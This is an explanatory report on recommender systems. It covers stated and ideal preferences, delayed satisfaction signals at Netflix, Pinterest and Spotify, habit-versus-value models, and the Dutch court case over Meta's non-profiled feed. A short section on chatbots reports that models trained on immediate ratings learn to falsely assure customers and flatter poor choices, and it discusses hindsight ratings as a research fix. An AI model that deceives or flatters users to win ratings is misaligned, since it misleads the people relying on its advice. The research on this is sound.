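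The workshop paper acknowledges that a platform can use this freedom to experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. According to former Facebook employees, the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. It is easier to tell the public that users disliked a post than that the company judged it false. If so, the survey was partly a way to defend a decision and not an open attempt to learn what users wanted, though demoting the posts may still have been sensible.

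A company can just as easily report results selectively. Suppose it tests a new feed with ten survey questions, and the feed has no effect on any of them. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, each question has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a favorable result by luck. If the answers are independent, there is about a 22 per cent chance that at least one will. The company could then issue an accurate press release that mentions only that question, and readers would have no way to know about the other nine.

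## What changes when people state their ideals or goals directly?

When a platform surveys people about a video, it learns what they thought of that video but not what they would rather have seen, because the survey covers only what the feed has already shown them. The platform could instead ask people what they would ideally like to read or watch, or what they are trying to achieve, and rank by the answers.

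An ideal preference is what a person says they would ideally want, as opposed to what they say they actually want. Someone may actually want to read about a paternity scandal but ideally want to read about personal finance. Both are stated preferences, and asking a person for both shows where the two differ.

### Recommending the ideal article

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one recommender for each kind of preference. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each post, people used sliders to rate how likely they were to read the article now, how likely they were to save it for later, how much they actually wanted to read it, and how much they ideally wanted to read it.

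The researchers set aside ten of these articles as possible recommendations, choosing them by how much people's actual and ideal preferences differed. For each of the ten, they trained one model to predict a person's actual preference and another to predict the ideal one. Both models used the person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to be recommended the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or any of the ten. They preregistered their predictions and analysis. The two models often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose two recommendations would have differed. If the three groups were about equal in size, that is a little under 60% of the people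 in the actual and ideal groups.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

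The scores are on seven-point scales. People chose the ideal-based recommendations less often and enjoyed them less, but felt better off afterwards. A replacement for clicks needs to distinguish what people choose from what leaves them feeling better off in this way. However, the difference in willingness to return was only 0.18 points, which would be hard to notice in practice.

The experiment is weak evidence for watchlists. Its models used people's ratings of how likely they were to save each article, but combined them with the read-now ratings, and the paper's main text gives no separate figure for what the save ratings contributed. Participants also rated every post on a 100-point slider, which provides far more information than a platform gets from an occasional bookmark.

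### How much the experiment proves

Personalisation helped less with ideal preferences than with actual ones. In the training data, the articles that the models picked for each person scored 68.3 out of 100 on ideal preference, while giving everyone the single article with the highest average would have scored 65.1. For actual preferences, personalisation raised the score about twice as much, from 52.5 to 59.1. A service could apparently get much of the benefit for ideal preferences by recommending the same article to everyone.

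The recommender for actual preferences was also a weak baseline. In simulations on people in the training data, the ideal-based article scored 14.8 points higher on ideal preference and only 4.4 points lower on actual preference. A platform with years of clicks can probably find much more tempting items, so the same change might reduce its readership by more than the 12 percentage points lost here.

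Each person received only one article, and their choice was unlike the one people face in a feed. They could read the recommended article or let the researchers pick one of the ten at random, and 60 per cent of the ideal group chose the random pick. Everyone then had to read the recommended article anyway, which prevented a misleading comparison between self-selected groups of readers. Khambatta and colleagues found that the significant effects didn't depend on whether people had chosen the article. In an ordinary feed, however, people who skip an article get no benefit from it.

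The benefits are also self-reported. Even before reading, the ideal group expected the recommendation to make them better off than the comparison group did (4.06 versus 3.37). This gap of 0.69 points barely changed after reading, when it was 0.71, so people may have been judging the type of article rather than anything it did for them. Someone who believes that finance tips are good for people could rate these tips as beneficial without learning anything from them. The experiment didn't follow participants to see whether they used the advice or came back for more.

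### What people say they want from a political feed

An article about pensions mostly affects its reader, but showing people the political content they want on reflection may also harm others. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes a February 2023 study of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all of these tweets in random order and, for each one, judged the author's emotions and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

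Tweets selected by the engagement-ranking algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations (0.75 among political tweets). They also contained more hostility between political sides, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left users feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Users valued the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, by 0.06, but valued its political tweets less, by 0.18.

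The researchers then built a third timeline from the users' answers. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets by the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

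Agan and colleagues found that people showed almost no preference for their own racial group in their stated ratings of Facebook posts. Politics may be different because people favour their own side deliberately as well as by reflex. If so, measuring reflective interest more accurately won't remove this preference, and a platform that wants to limit it will need a second objective.

The researchers tried a mild version of this by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. With only three possible answers there are many ties, so the rule can affect many of the choices. Someone who said yes to 14 tweets, for example, could lose the four most hostile ones and still get ten they had asked for.

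This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the third timeline. Half the tweets came from an algorithm that favours engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. A platform could search a much larger pool, but it would have to predict most people's answers, whereas the researchers already had them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the algorithm has changed since 2023.

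*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* reports a more hopeful result on political balance. Twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 each arranged a feed from 15 Facebook posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Their feeds put more reliable sources at the top than a feed sorted by the posts' total engagement, and mixed left and right about as much. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content.

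The researchers used invented people to reduce the pressure on participants to make themselves look good, but this also changed the question. People may want balance for a stranger and agreement for themselves, which would explain why the Twitter users' answers produced a more one-sided feed.

Before the interviews, the researchers looked for a gap between behaviour and stated wishes. People had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more. Of 38 people who otherwise qualified, 34 engaged with some type of low-quality post to which they gave no more than one coin. This figure may overstate how common the gap is, because an equal division would give each post only 1.25 coins, so someone with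 no strong preference could easily meet the definition. The researchers excluded the four people without a gap from the interviews because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap rather than how common it is.

Two participants wanted to build educational, trustworthy feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable. They ended up with feeds much like the engagement-based one. A platform that lets users state "trustworthy" as an ideal will often have to decide which sources qualify, and its judgement will then shape the feed as much as the users' does.

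### Starting from a goal

A goal is more specific than an ideal because it describes a result, and a system can check a person's progress toward it. *Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems* (2024) explains that a recommended item in education is supposed to be a means to learning. A student may dislike algebra exercises that teach them to solve equations, or enjoy a video that teaches them nothing. Learning is harder to measure than clicks, but a later test can show whether the exercises helped.

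A stated goal alone doesn't determine what to recommend. Jannach et al. (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, note that an educational system also has to account for what the student already understands and how they learn. Some systems for nutrition and behaviour change factor in the user's ability and the task's difficulty. A runner preparing for a first five-kilometre race and one preparing for a marathon may both say they want to get fitter, but they need different plans.

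Music offers a simple case in which researchers have tested the idea. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, asked more than 300 people to choose a genre to explore over six weeks. Their system scored each song in the genre by how well it matched the person's current taste and how typical it was of the genre:

score = w × match with current taste + (1 − w) × typicality of the genre

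Suppose one jazz song scores 0.9 for taste and 0.3 for typicality, while another scores 0.4 and 0.8. With w at 0.8, the first song ranks higher, by 0.78 to 0.48. With w at 0.2, the second ranks higher, by 0.72 to 0.42. From the second session on, participants could set w with a slider, so they controlled how quickly they moved away from familiar music.

Over the four sessions, people found the playlists increasingly helpful for exploring the genre, and the improvement was greater for those who moved further from their current taste. Their most-played songs on Spotify also moved somewhat closer to the chosen genre. Listening data is better evidence than questionnaire answers, but the study's playlists were saved to their Spotify accounts, so some of the shift may come from people playing what they had agreed to try.

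Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, tested how quickly to introduce listeners to a chosen genre. One group got songs from that genre immediately. Two other groups started near their favourite songs and moved towards the genre over six rounds of 20 songs. For one of these two groups, the system also used listeners' likes and dislikes to choose the route.

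People who moved gradually to the new genre liked 44.8 songs on average, compared with 14.3 in the group that started with it immediately, partly because they received more familiar music. A fairer comparison is the proportion of songs in the new genre that people liked, which was 34 per cent in the gradual groups and 12 per cent in the other. The gradual groups also liked the genre more at the end, scoring 4.87 against 1.94 on a seven-point scale. Using feedback seemed to help further, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

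Only 21 of the 30 people who started the experiment finished it, leaving six in the group that jumped straight in, and some participants worked for the music video company that supplied the data. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence. But the experiment suggests that it is sensible to let people state their goal and use their behaviour to help the system work out how to get them there.

### Why Netflix dropped its stars

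Netflix was more skeptical of stated preferences. At a press briefing in March 2017, its vice-president of product, Todd Yellin, said members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings In Favor Of Thumbs Up* (2017) quotes his example of a five-star documentary about unrest in Ukraine and a three-star Adam Sandler film. According to Variety, he said Netflix had made ratings less important because "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important". In April, Netflix replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

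If Yellin is right, star ratings mostly show what people aspire to watch, and a service that relies on those ratings will recommend films they don't play. His argument fits the Netflix view that Ekstrand and Willemsen describe, in which implicit signals nearly always beat explicit ones.

Netflix also had more practical reasons. It explained in its announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, that many members were confused about what the stars did, because ratings on shopping and review sites contribute to a public average. In tests, thumbs produced three times as many ratings. Liedtke (2017), in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away*, reported that Netflix was dissatisfied with how much feedback it got from its 94 million subscribers. So the change was partly a way to collect more feedback. Netflix also kept using old star ratings for personalisation, and a thumbs-up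 is still a stated preference, though a cruder one than a star rating.

The stars could still be accurate despite Yellin's observation, because a rating measures how much someone liked a film, not how often they wanted something of that kind, which is what a viewing count measures. One commenter on the Variety report would play light television in the background repeatedly but watch something good only once, with full attention, so counting plays would make the background television look more valuable.

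Khambatta and colleagues' experiment supports Yellin on one point, since people were more likely to choose articles that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt better off with articles based on their ideals, and said they would pay about 19 per cent more for the service that recommended them. That should interest a company that sells subscriptions, although the payment was hypothetical and the service had recommended only one article, which they hadn't yet read. The Twitter study also found that people valued the political tweets selected by a behaviour-based system less than those in a chronological list.

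Someone who gives a documentary five stars may still be too tired to watch one tonight, so this evidence doesn't show that Netflix should have ranked films by stars alone. The service could use viewing data to judge what suits the evening and ratings to judge which kinds of film should get more space over a month. To test whether that was an improvement, it would need to measure more than viewing hours, which favor films that people put on more often whether or not anyone values them more.

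### Goals that are out of date or too flattering

Stated interests can also be incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, an October 2026 study of personalised news, compared 698 readers' stated interests with their clicks. For 77 per cent of readers, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But the average overlap between stated interests and the full set of most-read categories was only 0.23, calculated as the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on either. A reader who names five interests and mostly reads five categories, two of them the same, would score 2 out of 8, or 0.25.

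The mismatch doesn't show which list is closer to reflective interest. The reader may click on celebrity news against their better judgement, or may have discovered that they like astronomy articles and never updated their profile. A system that recommended only stated interests would remove both topics. A better system would occasionally show the reader the main differences and ask which topics they want to keep.

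Goals go out of date too, whether people pick them from a menu or describe them in their own words. Someone who asks for Spanish lessons before a holiday may not want them afterwards. Skipped lessons don't show whether the person has lost interest, just as leaving a saved item unopened doesn't. A service could avoid some of this guesswork by asking for an end date when someone sets a goal.

Self-flattery is harder to correct because people can claim admirable tastes without giving anything up. With separate sliders, a person can give every serious article a high score. The ten coins help because each coin for a science article is one fewer for a funny video, but people still don't have to read what they give coins to.

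A service can test an ambitious goal before relying on it fully. If someone says they want to get into opera, it could add a few short arias similar to music they already like and leave most of the playlist unchanged. If they play the arias and ask for more, the service can offer longer recordings. If they skip every aria for a month, it can ask whether they would like to try something else.

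## Can satisfaction that shows only later be used for ranking?

Surveys and stated goals depend on people describing themselves accurately. A service can avoid this by observing what people do later. If someone finishes a series, comes back the following week and renews their subscription, the recommendations probably gave them more than brief satisfaction. But this evidence arrives weeks late, and it reflects the person's whole experience of the service rather than any one film.

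### One answer for a thousand recommendations

Suppose a streaming service shows each member 40 titles a day, and members decide once a month whether to renew. The service then observes one decision per member for about 1,200 recommendations, and that decision also depends on things like the price, changes at home and what rival services offer. If 97 per cent of members renew anyway, a single good recommendation will barely change the renewal rate. An experiment needs about 450,000 members in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 97 to 97.1 per cent. Detecting a rise in clicks from 5 to 5.5 per cent takes about 31,000 per group, and the clicks can be counted the same day.

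Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total future reward, is designed for delayed outcomes. But it needs a lot of interaction data and has to choose among an enormous number of items. Public data may not help much. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) tested such methods on public review datasets and found that the methods did steadily worse as they gave more weight to future rewards. The paper's explanation is that the datasets contain hardly any long-term effects to learn. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from companies studying their own users.

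### Netflix's proxies

Netflix would like to optimise for retention but considers it impractical to do so directly, so it trains its system on a proxy reward (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024, *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*). The proxy reward is a score for each recommendation, calculated from what the member did with it, such as playing the title, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up.

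Suppose starting a title earns 1 point and finishing it earns 3 more. If 20 per cent of members start a lurid thriller and 10 per cent of those finish it, it earns 0.20 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.26 points per recommendation. If 12 per cent start a documentary and 60 per cent of those finish it, it earns 0.12 + 0.072 × 3, or about 0.34. The documentary therefore ranks above the thriller, though it would rank below it if only starts counted.

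Engineers choose the reward formula by trial and error. They guess which behaviour reflects lasting satisfaction, write it into the reward, train a new system and run an experiment with members. They use the long-run measure to decide which proxies to keep, which takes far less data than training the system on that measure.

The proxy can also arrive late, because a member may take weeks to finish a series. If Netflix waited, its system would be out of date and particularly bad at recommending new titles. Netflix therefore predicts the missing feedback from what the member has done so far and uses the prediction in the reward. As Pan and colleagues acknowledge, this still relies entirely on observed behaviour. The approach lets engineers reason about a simple formula for finishing and liking, and leave the complicated patterns to the prediction model.

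Pan and colleagues also report that models that were more accurate on past data often produced flat or negative results in live tests. They attribute this to proxies that are not fully aligned with long-term satisfaction. A more accurate model is better at finding items that score well on the proxy formula, including those that score well for the wrong reasons, so Netflix has to keep adjusting the formula as its models improve.

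Netflix's newer work follows the same pattern. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker built on a large language model. The ranker's stated objective is long-term member utility, but the examples it learns to rank highly are mostly long plays and strong explicit feedback. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) likewise describes plays and thumbs as Netflix's proxies for retention. Retention is itself a proxy for satisfaction, so the connection to reflective interest can fail in two places. Plays and thumbs may not predict retention, and a member may stay subscribed only because they forgot to cancel.

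### Which early signs predict a return?

Pinterest searched for its proxies more systematically. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from one day's behaviour which infrequent users would become active. Infrequent users had used the service on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, and becoming active meant using it on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4 per cent did. Given one person who would become active and one who wouldn't, the model correctly identified the future active user 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

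Clicking more than usual seemed to be a good sign until the researchers adjusted for how many images the person had seen, when it became a bad sign. The same happened with light browsing across many topics. Saves and deep exploration of related images were good signs with or without the adjustment. This is better public evidence for the value of saves than the workshop participants had offered, but it is still a correlation. For example, someone who starts planning a wedding will save a lot of images that day and come back often for the next fortnight, however good the recommendations are.

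Wang and colleagues added predictions of later saves, downloads and screenshots to Pinterest's ranking score, so that an image could get credit for what people did later in the same session. They chose the weights to keep immediate engagement about the same. In live experiments lasting three to four weeks, the number of weekly users rose by about 0.1 per cent.

### Learning from half an outcome

Even a good proxy may have too little data for new releases. Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later, but a podcast released last week has no two-month record. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed a way to learn from the part of the outcome that is already visible. A bandit is an algorithm that chooses between trying uncertain options and sticking with ones that have done well.

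The outcome to be predicted is a person's average engagement with a show over the 60 days after the recommendation. Each day provides a little more of the data. The system uses older shows with complete records to estimate how well the first days predict the rest. For a new show, it starts with an estimate of the likely outcome, then updates that estimate and its uncertainty every day.

Suppose new shows average 10 days of listening out of 60, with a standard deviation of 4. After a week, the forecast for one show, based on early listening, is 16 days, with a typical error of 3. The system gives this forecast a weight of 4² ÷ (4² + 3²) = 0.64, so its estimate for the show rises from 10 to 10 + 0.64 × 6 ≈ 13.8 days, with an uncertainty of 2.4. After a month, the forecast is 12 days, with a typical error of 1. It already includes the first week's data, so it replaces the earlier forecast. Combining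 it with the original average of 10 gives an estimate of about 11.9 days, with an uncertainty of just under 1.

The system chooses what to recommend using Thompson sampling. It draws a random value from its probability distribution for each show and recommends the show with the highest value. Against an established show known to achieve 14 days, the new show would win nearly half the draws after a week but only about one in 70 after a month. The system therefore tries the new show often while its estimate is uncertain, then mostly stops recommending it before anyone has a full 60-day result.

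The method works only as well as early behaviour predicts later behaviour. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the system loses through poor choices while it learns, and the limit is tighter when early data reveals more about the final result. The original *Impatient Bandits* (2023) found that shows in the same category differ greatly in how well they keep listeners, so knowing a show's category wouldn't be enough to predict retention. A live test at Spotify favoured the method, and it is now a core part of the company's recommender.

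This solves the problem of delay, but Spotify still had to choose which later outcome to measure. Sixty days of listening is better evidence of satisfaction than one click, since few people play a podcast for two months out of curiosity. It is still a count of behaviour, so it would be high for someone who falls asleep to the same chat show every night, whether or not they value the show.

### Effects that reverse

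Like Meta's cut in notifications, some ranking changes have an early effect that later reverses. In one of two examples reported in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5 per cent less, but by three months viewing had recovered and was higher than in the holdout.

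Facebook ran the reverse experiment by using fewer quality terms in the ranking score for a random group of users. These terms lower the rank of content such as clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show adverts. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users.

A company that decided after three or four weeks would have kept the tabloid videos and dropped the quality terms. The harm probably takes longer to appear because people need many disappointments to learn that a feed isn't worth opening. Facebook's experiment may understate the damage, because the group was too small to change what publishers produced. If Facebook had removed the terms for everyone, publishers would have had a reason to make more clickbait.

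Both results are second-hand. YouTube's figures come from Cristos Goodrow of YouTube, quoted in a book by John Doerr. Facebook's come from internal documents and a later book by Jeff Horwitz. The workshop paper does not report the size of the two-year effect.

In a recent example from Pinterest, Wang and colleagues penalised images that people were predicted to open and close within a second. Overall results in the main feed improved at first, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less frequent users. For these users, closing an image within half a second was a better sign of disinterest. With separate thresholds for frequent and less frequent users, the trends stayed positive for both groups in a month-long test.

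Waiting longer doesn't always reverse the early result, however. Several platforms told the workshop that users given chronological feeds were still spending less time and returning less often after months or years. So retention may give a company good reason to remove clickbait from an engagement-ranked feed, but not much reason to abandon engagement ranking.

### System-2 Recommenders

All these methods treat coming back as a good sign. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) builds this directly into its model. In the model, people visit more often when what they consume is useful enough to outweigh a natural decline in visits, and they lose interest if they consume too much at once. The model doesn't account for visits people would rather not have made.

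In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues try to separate impulsive visits from deliberate ones. They build on the model of impulsive (System 1) and deliberate (System 2) decisions in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In that model, whenever an item appeals to System 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The length of a session alone therefore doesn't show whether the items were valuable or just hard to resist. The decision to open the app again next week is more likely to be deliberate, so Agarwal and colleagues look for evidence of value in return visits.

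They don't assume that every return is deliberate. Their claim is that impulse brings people back soon or not at all, while value has a longer effect. They express this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. Here the events are visits:

visit rate = μ + sum over past sessions of [a₁b₁ × e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂ × e^(−b₂s)]

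In this formula, s is the time since a session, and μ is the rate at which the person would visit regardless of past sessions. A session prompts a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through value. These effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂ respectively, and b₁ is larger by assumption.

The researchers' simulations mostly use b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1. If time is measured in days, a moreish session and a useful one might raise the visit rate as follows:

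| Time since the session | Moreish (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) | Useful (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.70 extra visits a day | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The moreish session and the useful one each directly prompt half an extra visit in total, so a service that only counted return visits would rate them equally. The moreish session has the larger effect for the first 11 hours, and the useful one after that. The model learns from this difference in timing.

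To connect visits to content, the model represents each item's features as a list of numbers. Each user has two lists of weights, one for what they find moreish and one for what they find useful. Multiplying a session's average features by these weights determines a₁ and a₂. Once the service has estimated the usefulness weights, it can rank any item by its expected usefulness, including items the user has never seen.

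### What the method assumes

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of weights and fading rates fits a given pattern of visits, and that estimates from the standard method approach this set as data accumulates. The proof requires that the two fading rates differ and that sessions vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. For at least one short period, the items on offer must also be the same no matter when the user arrives. The items' features and how they translate into extra visits must be known in advance.

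The hardest condition to meet, which the researchers call crucial, is that a session's content must not depend on when the person visited before. Most feeds break this condition because they respond to recent activity. If an app shows its best material to people who have been away for a week, those people will have good sessions because of their absence, and the model can confuse the cause of a visit with its result. A service could meet the condition by randomising part of some users' feeds.

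The only tests used data simulated from the model itself. The estimates got closer to the true values with more sessions. The method couldn't separate impulse from value when both effects faded at the same rate, but it could when b₁ was 4 and b₂ was 1. In that case, ranking by the estimated usefulness weights achieved the highest usefulness possible in the simulation. Ranking by a mixture of the two lists, which stood in for engagement, lost almost half of that usefulness even when the lists conflicted only slightly.

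These results show that the estimation works if people behave as the model assumes. But the test of fading rates used 1,024 simulated samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single user, and someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need about 140 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would make the method more practical but would also hide differences in what each of them finds useful.

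Maximising visits alone would defeat the purpose, because in this model a service can also raise visits by making every session moreish. Even a service that maximised total usefulness over time might sometimes choose a slightly less useful item because it was moreish enough to bring people back sooner.

### Habit comes back too

People also come back out of habit, which is the main objection to every method that relies on return visits. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. Their mathematics can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but they assume that the slow one reflects utility rather than habit.

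How much this matters depends on the kind of habit. If someone opens an app at every bus stop, whatever it showed them last time, the habit mostly raises μ, the rate that doesn't depend on content, and does little harm to the ranking. The problem is worse if certain content creates the habit, for example a stream of mostly dull clips with an occasional brilliant one that keeps people checking for weeks. That effect would be slow and depend on the content, so the model would count it as value and recommend more of the same.

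Pinterest's reasoning has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues argue that deeper actions lengthen sessions, which brings users back sooner and so improves retention. People whose sessions lasted more than 20 minutes typically came back 2.7 hours sooner than those with shorter sessions. The researchers acknowledge that this is not causal evidence, but even a causal link would fit a compulsive user as well as a satisfied one. They call moving from one related image to the next a "rabbit hole" and treat it as a good sign.

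Interrupting people's use of a service could help to tell habit from value. In an experiment Morewedge describes, many people who had been paid to leave Facebook for four weeks stayed away after the payments stopped. If someone stops using a service after a break and doesn't miss it, their earlier visits were weak evidence of value. A short wait before an app opens, like the one One Sec adds, is a milder interruption. A platform could compare the kinds of content people come back for after a break with the kinds its model labels useful.

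A platform could also ask a small sample of returning users whether they came back out of habit or for a purpose, as Lukoff and colleagues did for phone use. Asking whether they intend to return wouldn't be enough. If people came back to certain content mostly out of habit and regretted it the next day, the platform would have reason to stop counting those returns in that content's favour. This needs far fewer answers than ranking by surveys, because the answers are used only to test the model, not to train it.

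### Hindsight feedback for chatbots

Developers of language models have a similar problem. They commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of responses, and people usually give those ratings before they know whether the advice was any good. For example, a shop's chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely assuring a customer that a television has the feature they want. The customer finds out only after taking the television home.

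In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues propose having evaluators rate a chatbot's advice only after seeing its outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so evaluators read a plausible simulated account of the purchase and its result. In tests on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, chatbots trained on these hindsight ratings served users' actual goals better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings, which had learned to make customers feel good about poor choices.

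Hindsight ratings avoid the problem with habit because they record a judgement rather than a return visit, but they would be harder to use for a feed. A simulation can easily include the fact that a television lacks a feature, but simulating how someone will feel tomorrow about an hour of short videos would require already knowing their reflective interest, which is what the service is trying to learn.

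## What happens when users can choose a feed that does not profile them?

A service could also stop estimating what each person wants and let people choose how it orders their feed. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Its order doesn't depend on a profile of the user, so it is one kind of non-profiled feed. The largest platforms in the European Union have had to offer a non-profiled option since 2023.

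### Choosing a feed in advance

Someone who picks a feed on Sunday for the coming month isn't looking at any particular post, so no post can tempt them. Suppose an evening with a chronological feed gives them 2 units of value at the time and 3 later, because they stop sooner and sleep better, while an evening with the profiled feed gives 4 at the time and nothing later. With the same β of 0.4 as in the example of the documentary and the action film, they would choose the chronological feed on Sunday but the profiled feed if they decided that evening.

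| | Chosen for next month | Chosen for tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 0.4 × (2 + 3) = 2 | 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 |
| Profiled feed | 0.4 × (4 + 0) = 1.6 | 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 4 |

If the setting lasts, a person can choose a feed once, in advance, and keep it. If the app returns to the profiled feed every time they close it, they have to choose again at each opening, when the temptation is strongest. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would have to change the setting about 300 times a month.

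A lasting setting doesn't always reflect a considered choice, though. People may switch in annoyance after one bad evening, without knowing what the other feed would show them, and most just keep the default. The choice is also all-or-nothing. Giving up the profiled feed means losing the stranger's astronomy posts along with the celebrity divorces, so a person may keep it for the astronomy without endorsing the rest.

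### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers this choice in two articles. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options for changing them. If a platform has several options, Article 27(3) requires it to let users select one and change it at any time. This setting must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the interface where the ranking happens.

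Article 38 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must provide at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. Because the duty covers each system, a chronological home feed isn't enough if the app also has a separate stream of recommended videos.

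Making the switch easy to reach gives people a freer choice but weakens it as a commitment. Someone who leaves the profiled feed on Sunday can return on Tuesday night with a tap or two, so the switch holds people to their plan much less firmly than the Philippine savings accounts did.

The law doesn't require a non-profiled feed to follow any particular order. Meta offers posts from followed accounts in chronological order, while TikTok announced in August 2023 that people who turned off personalisation would see videos popular where they live and around the world. A list of popular videos ignores the individual's profile but still ranks by everyone's combined engagement. If Lerman is right that impulsive reactions vary less between people than considered ones, such a list could reflect impulsive interest more than a profiled feed does, because differences in individual taste would cancel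 out when everyone's engagement is combined, leaving mostly the impulses people share.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The most detailed test of these rules so far comes from the Netherlands. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed but switched users back to the profiled one whenever they closed the app or website, according to *Neem de macht over je tijdlijn* (2026) by the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond. In April 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order before the Dutch elections that October.

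The court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), it reasoned that users choose a non-profiled feed deliberately and do not deliberately undo that choice by moving to another part of the app. The court found that making users choose again each time they open the app causes "choice fatigue" and is contrary to Article 25, the DSA's rule against manipulative design, and to the purpose of Articles 27(3) and 38.

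The court ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice when they changed sections or reopened the app. Meta also had to make the option easy to reach on the Instagram home page for Android, the Facebook home page, and the Reels short-video sections of both services. It had two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, but some 4 per cent of users were not due to see them until mid-March.

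Before the appeal ruling on 10 March, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law, and the case was mainly about urgency and penalties. Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, partly because Meta would have reached the old maximum so quickly. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At the daily rate, Meta would reach the new maximum in 100 days instead of 50.

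The appeal court also rejected a complaint about the small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram, which opens a menu with the other feed. It found that users could plausibly recognise a common menu symbol. But people who don't know that there is another feed have no reason to tap it. Neither court ruled on a more serious complaint, that the non-profiled version lacked essential functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. If a platform removes useful features from one feed, people may avoid that feed even if they prefer its order of posts, so low use is weak evidence of which order they prefer.

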